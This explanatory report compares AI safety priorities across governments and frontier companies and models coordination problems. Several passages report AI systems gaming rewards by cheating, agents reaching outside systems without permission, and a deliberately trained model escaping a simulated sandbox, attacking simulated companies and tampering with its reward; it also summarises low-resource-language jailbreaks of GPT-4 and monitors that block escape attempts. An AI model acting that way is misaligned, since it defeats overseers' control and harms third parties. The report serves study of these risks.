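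A 2024 technical standard, which has since become a national standard, lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of people's rights. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover the list. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. To check for excessive caution, the standard also requires that the model refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it should answer.

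China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers frontier risks but sets no penalties. Chinese standards bodies published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the national internet regulator. It divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include loss of control, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and emotional dependence on AI. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles.

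Chinese leaders see development as part of security. A country that depends on foreign technology is vulnerable to its suppliers, and American export controls on chips have made that argument more persuasive in Beijing. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 extends the argument to other countries, calling for shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries, along with work on safety. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to technology could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported.

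Outsiders can reasonably suspect that China has a second motive, because countries that build on Chinese open-weight models join a market that Chinese companies lead. The policy serves China's advantage even if its concern about inequality is sincere. The disagreement over political content is about values, so technical evidence is unlikely to reduce it. China and Western governments seem closest on the facts of frontier risk, since China's 2025 framework lists much the same dangers as the European code. The Chinese documents contain little about protecting citizens from their own government's use of AI.

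### India and other developing countries

India's first spending priority is giving its people and companies the means to use and build AI. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (10,372 crore). The cabinet's original plan gave about 44 per cent of the money to computing capacity and about 0.2 per cent to the programme for safe and trusted AI. Chips cost far more than researchers, so these shares exaggerate the difference in priority, but safety clearly ranked lower.

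India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 reject a separate AI law for now and favor innovation over restraint, all else being equal. They still call for a risk framework suited to Indian conditions, and India has a safety institute that works through universities and other partners. The most important harms in India include deepfakes, fraud, and systems that fail in Indian languages or discriminate by caste.

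Many other developing countries start from a similar position. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 puts skills, data and infrastructure alongside risk management. Some countries are also pursuing regulation. Brazil announced a 23 billion reais AI investment plan in 2024, and later that year its Senate passed a bill with risk-based duties like Europe's.

#### The argument for development first

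Those who want development to come first argue that going without AI also does harm. A clinic with no specialist, for example, is worse off without a diagnostic tool than with one that occasionally makes mistakes. They add that a handful of foreign companies create the frontier risks, and a poor country can do little about them with its small budget. Expensive safety rules may also favour the large foreign companies that can afford to comply. Finally, a country needs computers and trained people before it can test anything, so in practice development has to come before safety.

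The reply is that unsafe systems harm poorer countries too, sometimes more than richer ones. Cyberattacks and pathogens cross borders, and a hospital with old software and no security staff is an easier target. Safeguards may also be weaker for people who don't speak a major language. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and put them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the figure doesn't describe current systems, but the weakness has a general cause, which is that developers concentrate their safety training on the languages for which they have the most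 data.

The case for putting development first is strongest for basic research on frontier models. India would probably gain little by moving a large share of its computing budget into work that richer countries already fund. The case is much weaker for cyber defence, fraud prevention and testing in local languages, because foreign developers have less reason to do that work and a country that neglects it puts its own people at risk. A few more engineers who can test models in Tamil or Swahili would add to both capacity and safety.

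The remaining disagreement is mostly about values, especially whether exclusion from AI is as serious a harm as an accident. Commercial advantage also plays a part, because Indian and Brazilian companies would benefit from cheap public computing power. Some of these governments also doubt that the most extreme risks are close enough to justify giving anything up now.

### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Canada

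These four countries have strong researchers but do not lead frontier AI development. Most have chosen a kind of safety work that suits their economies, and all want AI adopted quickly at home.

Singapore specialises in testing. It is a small country that imports most of its frontier models, so it cannot control how foreign companies build them, but it can offer tools and standards that companies and governments trust. In late 2024 it organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, including in their own languages. In January 2026 it issued voluntary guidance for companies that deploy AI agents. Its approach does not include binding limits on frontier development.

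Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 whose main purpose is to promote research and use. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the law has no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring companies to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of systems that affect people's lives or rights. Developers have extra safety duties only for the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the European threshold. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

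In its 2024 budget, Canada planned to spend C$2.4 billion on AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million (about 2 per cent) for its safety institute. A proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada has since put some of its safety effort into shared research, and its institute helps fund Britain's Alignment Project.

Most of the differences among these countries come from what each stands to gain. Singapore benefits from being a neutral place for testing, while Japan and South Korea want to catch up in AI without driving away investment. Their documents show little disagreement about which risks exist.

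### Did new names change the work?

When Lutnick renamed the American institute in 2025, observers disagreed about what the change meant. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. ARI described the core mission as continuing under a new name, in a statement reported in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute's published work gives some support to both views.

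In November and December 2024, before the change, the American institute published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyber abilities and software development. It had run the tests with its British counterpart before or around the models' release. After the change, its public evaluations turned to Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and examined censorship. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After evaluating DeepSeek V4, it estimated that the American frontier was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

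Comparing prices or measuring a national lead is closer to market intelligence than to safety testing. This work follows from the centre's instructions in the Action Plan, which also include checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, as the law firm Steptoe notes. But the centre has continued its safety work too. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, covered safeguards and security as well as capabilities, and NIST also lists the centre's work on AI agents and measurement methods. The House Science Committee (2026) described the centre as testing the most advanced American and foreign models, so it may have continued to test American models without publishing the results.

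The centre has since stopped publishing its safety research, according to the Associated Press, and it has no permanent head. The centre's new name cannot be why it stopped publishing, because Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August 2026, before the administration adopted the term "super intelligence" and renamed the centre a second time.

A change in who directs the US AI testing centre may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while supporters hope the move will bring more attention and money.

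In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but changed very little else. The department said that existing programmes, contracts and partnerships would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

In February 2024, a progress report from Britain's AI institute included a test of whether language models gave different careers advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. A year later, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute continued its work on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems, along with some work on society. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on AI. Spending on alignment research rose after the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

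Comparing work before and after a renaming cannot isolate the effect of the name, because other things changed at the same time, such as a new president taking office, staff leaving or DeepSeek's sudden success. Still, the pattern suggests that the work changes when a government issues new instructions, and that the name is a poor guide to those instructions.

### Priorities by government

| Government | Funds or requires first | Leaves out or ranks lower | Main source of difference |
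|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats; keeping the lead; since late 2026, company controls on models | Binding rules, bias, consumer harms | Advantage |
| United Kingdom | Research on serious misuse and crime; alignment and control | Bias; compulsory testing before release | Facts and values |
| European Union | Legal duties covering rights, safety and systemic risks | Military and national security uses | Values |
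| China | Control of political content; domestic development; voluntary guidance on frontier risks | Limits on the state's own use of AI | Values and advantage |
| India | Computing power, skills and local languages | Frontier safety research; a separate AI law | Values and advantage |
| Singapore | Testing tools and voluntary standards | Binding limits on frontier models | Advantage |
| Japan | Research and adoption | Fines | Advantage |
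| South Korea | Adoption, with labelling and risk management | Heavy penalties | Advantage |
| Canada | Computing power, with a smaller research programme on safety | A general AI law | Advantage |

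## Where do AI companies put their safety effort?

The formal safety rules of the leading American AI companies concentrate on a few very large harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Chinese developers have published much less about these dangers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved engineers into security work and stopped some model training, and by the end of November the heads of both companies wanted industry-wide limits on frontier AI development. Meta's chief executive saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

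### What the company frameworks cover

Under a typical frontier safety framework, a model that crosses a danger threshold needs extra safeguards before release and, at higher danger levels, before further training. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the early policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient.

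The table draws on documents that the developers published in 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Risks that trigger action | Visible safety work | Missing or thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself; manipulation and loss of control in a separate legal framework | Monitoring models' reasoning, sealed test environments, misuse filters | Everyday harms; outside power to stop a training run |
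| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by models | Security, alignment training, interpretability, misuse filters | Everyday harms; a firm promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist human control | Interpretability, oversight of capable models, dangerous-capability tests | Everyday harms; staffing figures |
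| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons; loss of control since April 2026 | Tests before release, free tools for filtering harmful text | Alignment research on highly capable models |
| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Filters for weapons requests, tests of honesty | Published research and staffing figures |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Mainly the content and registration rules in Chinese law | Refusal training, content filters | Company thresholds for weapons or loss of control |
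| Shanghai AI Lab | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation, loss of control | Testing other developers' models | Power over what companies release |

Laws can change which risks a company tracks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main policy, the Preparedness Framework. A year later OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to meet Californian and European requirements. It covers the four risks that the European code requires developers to assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

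A threshold can also be so loose that it rarely forces a company to act. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit that allowed a model to lie in just under half of its answers on a test that puts it under pressure.

AI companies have weakened their promises to stop. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a careful company that stops on its own may let careless ones take the lead. The argument is reasonable, but if every company makes its caution depend on the others, none of them has to stop first.

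The frameworks largely leave out bias, job losses and sexual images made without consent. Companies handle some of these through usage rules and content moderation, which rarely delay a model's release. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI's framework did not include that kind of harm as a reason to hold back a release.

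In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) joined an industry pledge in December 2024 to test their models and set up safety teams, but by the end of 2025 none had published a frontier framework of its own. They do publish some safety work. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a filter that labels harmful text in 119 languages and dialects. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, and higher with a separate filter added. Because R1 is open-weight, users can run it without the filter.

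Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger. The lab then tested Chinese and American models and found none that crossed a red line. Chinese companies could adopt this method, but the lab cannot require them to.

### How resources moved in 2026

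Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, months before its safety problems became public. Its security staff had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

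In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. Over about a month, staff found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Some were broken, and others let a model earn the reward by cheating.

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission. In response, Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It conceded that its spring security drive, in which 150 engineers strengthened the company's own systems, had not covered evaluations, especially those run for it by other organisations.

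In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. It was losing experienced safety staff at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

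OpenAI and Anthropic both automated part of the supervision of their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's equivalent blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and calls a person.

More staff moved to safety work in November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 Anthropic employees were making the move. Without published safety budgets, outsiders can tell that safety effort is growing but not by how much.

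#### OpenAI's proposal on safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where accidents can kill people. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each gain in capability brings new behaviour and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

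The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the guidelines ask for:

- remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit their test environment
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if it does so too often
- hide a model's written reasoning from the software that grades it, so that the model does not learn to disguise its reasoning
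- attack the sealed test environment with partly trained models to find its gaps
- keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter
- monitor runs live and pause them automatically when something goes wrong

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore writes the safety case and judges whether it is good enough, whereas in aviation and nuclear power a regulator can refuse approval.

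### Misuse safeguards or alignment research

Safeguards against misuse already work, and engineers can measure their effects, so managers can see what they gain by assigning engineers to this work. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested "constitutional classifiers", filters that check both what a user asks and what the model answers. In an automated test, attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. Running the model with the filters took about 24 per cent more computing power.

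Alignment research has no comparable score, but filters aimed at users do little when the model itself causes the trouble. Developers also switch the filters off in some tests to measure what a model can do without them. They then depend on the model's own behaviour and on the containment around it.

To study where bad behaviour comes from, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement-learning environments where it could cheat. It then put the model into simulated versions of the year's incidents, with another AI system playing the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. Neither the company's public models nor the same model before this training behaved as badly.

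The model also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded it for doing so. A single flaw in training produced both a loss-of-control problem and a misuse problem, which makes it harder to treat work on the two as competing priorities. The result is limited because Anthropic concentrated the faulty tasks on purpose, every attack was simulated, and the company was studying its own systems. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training explains all misalignment.

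OpenAI puts less trust in alignment for now. It relies heavily on sealed training environments without live internet access because it cannot yet be sure how its models will behave. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, go further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. If they are right, alignment research would have to be combined with a limit on capability.

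### Closed or open-weight release

Because a company can't monitor or recall an open-weight model, its safety work has to come before release. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. That version still did not reach the level that OpenAI's policy calls High. Such a test covers only the attack methods that exist at the time, and the weights remain available after better methods appear.

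Supporters of open release argue that it lets outside researchers study the models properly and keeps users from depending on a few suppliers. An industry letter in July 2026 appealed to open-source software's tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic published its own position three days later, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. But Anthropic denied ever calling for a ban on open weights.

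Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate have a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives reduce what it can charge. Meta and the Chinese developers have used open releases to win users from companies that were ahead of them. Either side's safety arguments could still be correct, and which side is right probably depends on the model. A weak open-weight model helps researchers a lot and attackers little, but that balance changes as models become more capable.

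### Company staff or outside testers

Companies have good reasons to keep safety work in-house. Their own staff know how a model was built, can test it during training and can change it when they find a fault. Giving outsiders access increases the risk that weights or methods will leak. Outside testing can also go wrong. The incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in another organisation's test environment, where a mistake had left the internet connection open.

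Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the test environment, check it before each evaluation, let the model try to break out under supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The last step matters because a model tends to look for a way around an impossible task. These rules make testing safer, but they also let the company set the conditions under which others examine it.

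The main argument for outside testers is that a company has an interest in passing its own tests. Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", independent specialists who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their job as checking that the company follows its stated practices, reporting incidents, and assessing both training and finished models. Anthropic adopted the idea on its own in September and has begun working with them. OpenAI promised to do the same.

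An embedded evaluator can see much more than a tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks. But independence is harder to secure when the company grants the access and can presumably end it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) noted in late September that the industry had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

### Whether to slow development

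On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made the letter easier to sign. The signatories included senior executives, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself supported the letter in a statement that put the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

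By September, Amodei (2026) no longer thought a slowdown could wait. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was not enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the summer's incidents had shown what misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

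His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted to keep American controls on chip exports to China throughout. (Beijing's response belongs with the US-China talks.)

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Musk endorsed it, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help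 prevent misuse by customers, but would do much less to prevent accidents during testing or to stop companies from using unreleased models to build the next ones.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. On this view, each company can hold back a model that isn't ready, without a collective slowdown that also holds back models that are. But a company under pressure from rivals may decide too early that its model is ready. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two. For her, pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether companies do so by choice or because they have to, and no fixed delay can guarantee that.

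Other critics accept that development is too fast but don't trust the companies to control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and he objects to the industry regulating itself.

#### The White House accord

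The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They disagreed about slowing down, and the accord lets each company decide how fast to go. Its terms concern how carefully a company works. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor who visits periodically would be a weaker check than an evaluator who works at the company every day, and no court can enforce either promise under the accord.

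#### The November proposals

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time for security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei still opposed a complete stop because he thought it was unworkable and would benefit authoritarian states.

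Anthropic also adopted a small limit on its pace of development. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reported that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of development produces roughly as much progress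 as twelve weeks did before.

However, outsiders can't check whether the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the essay appeared, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

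In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's safety standard is far too low, and that by racing to set an example, the company pushes others to race as well.

Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve, but to pass the first one, a company would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model. They cite what OpenAI lost by pausing in September as the reason for common standards, since without them a careful company falls behind. The biggest difference from Amodei's proposal is that theirs doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

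### What companies can coordinate

The companies cooperate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 xAI and the Chinese developers were not members, so the Forum did not include every frontier developer even in the United States.

The Forum's members compare methods for testing models and publish technical reports on subjects such as biological thresholds. They helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, which is very little for companies of their size. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. For example, if one company finds a trick that defeats its filters, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. The warning does the sender little commercial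 harm, and the sender's own customers benefit if rivals do the same.

Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier. American and European competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that restrict competition. If several companies promised to delay their products, they could look like a cartel even if their purpose was safety, because they would be limiting supply and customers might pay more or wait longer. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can avoid this legal risk by acting alone and inviting others to follow, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators, but its rivals can stop following at any time.

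Governments could reduce the legal risk by writing the limits into law or by approving a narrow agreement in advance. They would have to make sure the companies did not use the agreement to keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI has suggested developing international technical standards through the safety institutes. Each country could adopt or ignore these standards, and OpenAI ruled out using them as a licensing system.

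Secrecy would still complicate a shared limit on the speed of AI development, because companies would need a common way to measure progress. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. To make the measure usable, the companies would have to show an outsider test data and results that they now keep from one another.

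## What would agreement on priorities gain, and why is it hard to reach?

Parties that agree on priorities can avoid paying for the same work twice, or pool money that would achieve little if spread thinly. They can miss out on these gains even when all of them would benefit, because they may want different agreements, hope that others will do the work, fear losing a race, or refuse inspections that would show whether they are keeping their word. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of each problem.

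### Dividing the work or pooling the money

Suppose two funders each have one unit of money and can choose between two approaches to the same safety problem. Approach A works with probability 0.4 and approach B with probability 0.3. The approaches succeed or fail independently, and both funders can use any approach that works.

| Money an approach needs | Chance of success with one unit on each | Chance of success with both units on A |
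|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| Two units | 0 | 0.4 |

When an approach needs only one unit, the funders should fund different approaches, because a second unit spent on A would add nothing. They then fail only if both approaches fail, so their chance of success is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58. When an approach needs two units, splitting the money leaves both projects too small to work, so the funders should pool it on A.

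Most research falls between these cases. A second unit might raise A's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. The funders would still do better to split up, and should pool their money on A only if the second unit raises that chance above 0.58.

The case for a common research agenda is strongest when small projects achieve little. For example, when an experiment requires training a large model, half the necessary computing power does not produce half the result. Common tests help for a different reason, which is that institutes can't easily compare their findings if each uses a different test.

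The case for diverse agendas is strongest when nobody knows which approach will work and the approaches would fail for different reasons. If approach A has a 0.4 chance of success and approach B can succeed only where A does, funding both still gives a 0.4 chance. Similarly, fifty teams working on interpretability could all fail together if they rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Some duplication is still useful, since a second team that repeats a test can catch the first team's errors.

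Disagreement can produce a good division of labour by accident. If one funder thinks A is more promising, the other prefers B, and each backs its favourite, they reach the 0.58 split without negotiating. If a scientific panel then convinces both that A is better and they still act separately, both fund A and the chance falls to 0.4. Agreeing on the facts can therefore make the result worse unless the funders also agree on who does what.

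Dividing the work requires trust. The funder that takes B has a 0.3 chance of finding something itself, rather than the 0.4 it could have had, and relies on the other funder to share A's results. If sharing works, both benefit. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how rivals who share research can learn as fast as they would separately while spending less, because neither repeats the other's discoveries.

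### Choosing between agreements

Two governments may both want to cooperate but prefer to work on different things. Suppose option X is joint work on cyber misuse and option Y is joint work on loss of control. In each cell, the first number is the benefit to government 1 and the second is the benefit to government 2.

| | Government 2 chooses X | Government 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1 chooses X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
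| **Government 1 chooses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both governments would rather work together on either project than work on different ones, but government 1 prefers X and government 2 prefers Y. Joint work on X and joint work on Y are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither government can gain by switching alone. If they cannot settle on either, each may choose at random with specific odds, which is a third, mixed equilibrium.

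Let p be the probability that government 1 chooses X. Government 2 then expects 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from choosing X. From choosing Y it expects p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. It will randomise only if it expects the same from both:

1 + p = 3 − 2p, so p = 2/3

By symmetry, government 2 chooses Y with probability 2/3. The governments' choices differ if both insist on their favourite (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9) or both give way (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), so they differ 5/9 of the time. Each government's expected benefit is 5/3, less than the 2 that the less satisfied government would get under either agreement.

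Tossing a coin or taking turns would give each government 2.5 on average. But a government that thinks it can outlast the other may hold out for 3.

Krasner found this kind of dispute in international communications, including broadcasting, satellites and the radio spectrum. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he argued that states could find deals that would benefit everyone but disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can do better without another doing worse. He attributed the results to the states' interests and relative power. If disputes over AI safety priorities are similar, better evidence about the risks will not resolve them, because each side already understands what it would gain.

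#### Why a lasting deal takes longer to reach

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states usually have to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then each resist the temptation to break it. Political scientists used to ask which of these two problems a given international issue posed.

A state that cares a lot about the future is less likely to cheat on an agreement, because cheating would end a long period of benefits. But it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will be bound by them for a long time.

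Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states hold out until one of them gives in. There are two possible deals, x and y, each a number between 0 and 1. State 1 gets x or y, and state 2 gets whatever is left of 1, so state 1 prefers the larger number, x. While they hold out, the states pay costs c₁ and c₂ for going without an agreement. The discount rate, r, is how quickly a benefit loses value to them as it moves into the future. If neither state gives in at the start, the expected delay is:

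(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Suppose x is 0.7, y is 0.3, both costs of delay are 0.2 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The states can expect to argue for four years. If they care more about the future and discount it by only 5 per cent, they can expect to argue for eight. With the discount rate back at 10 per cent, moving the deals closer together, to 0.6 and 0.4, cuts the four years to about 20 months. Raising both costs of delay to 0.5 instead cuts the four years to two and a half.

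A permanent international standard for testing frontier models would be harder to negotiate than a two-year trial of the same standard, because states gain more from holding out for their preferred version when the result will last. But a state also has less reason to honour an agreement that will soon end.

Fearon also showed that a state that loses less by going without an agreement has more bargaining power, and that a weaker state will accept a lopsided deal because its alternative is worse. Among equally powerful states, balanced deals are easier to enforce. When states expect any deal to be unenforceable, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. Public talks about AI priorities may therefore drag on because the participants disagree over terms, or because they never expected to carry out the result.

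A change in relative power makes bargaining even harder. Tingley studied bargaining in which one party expects to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The more the other party values the future, the more reason it has to act now, even if doing so harms both. A government that expects another country to gain power from AI could reason the same way about a deal that freezes current priorities.

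### Weakest links and best shots

AI safety is partly a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually treated the total amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. In some cases, the total depends instead on the smallest or largest contribution.

| Kind of public good | What sets the total | Example in AI safety | Main obstacle |
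|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | All contributions added together | A shared collection of incident reports | Everyone contributes too little |
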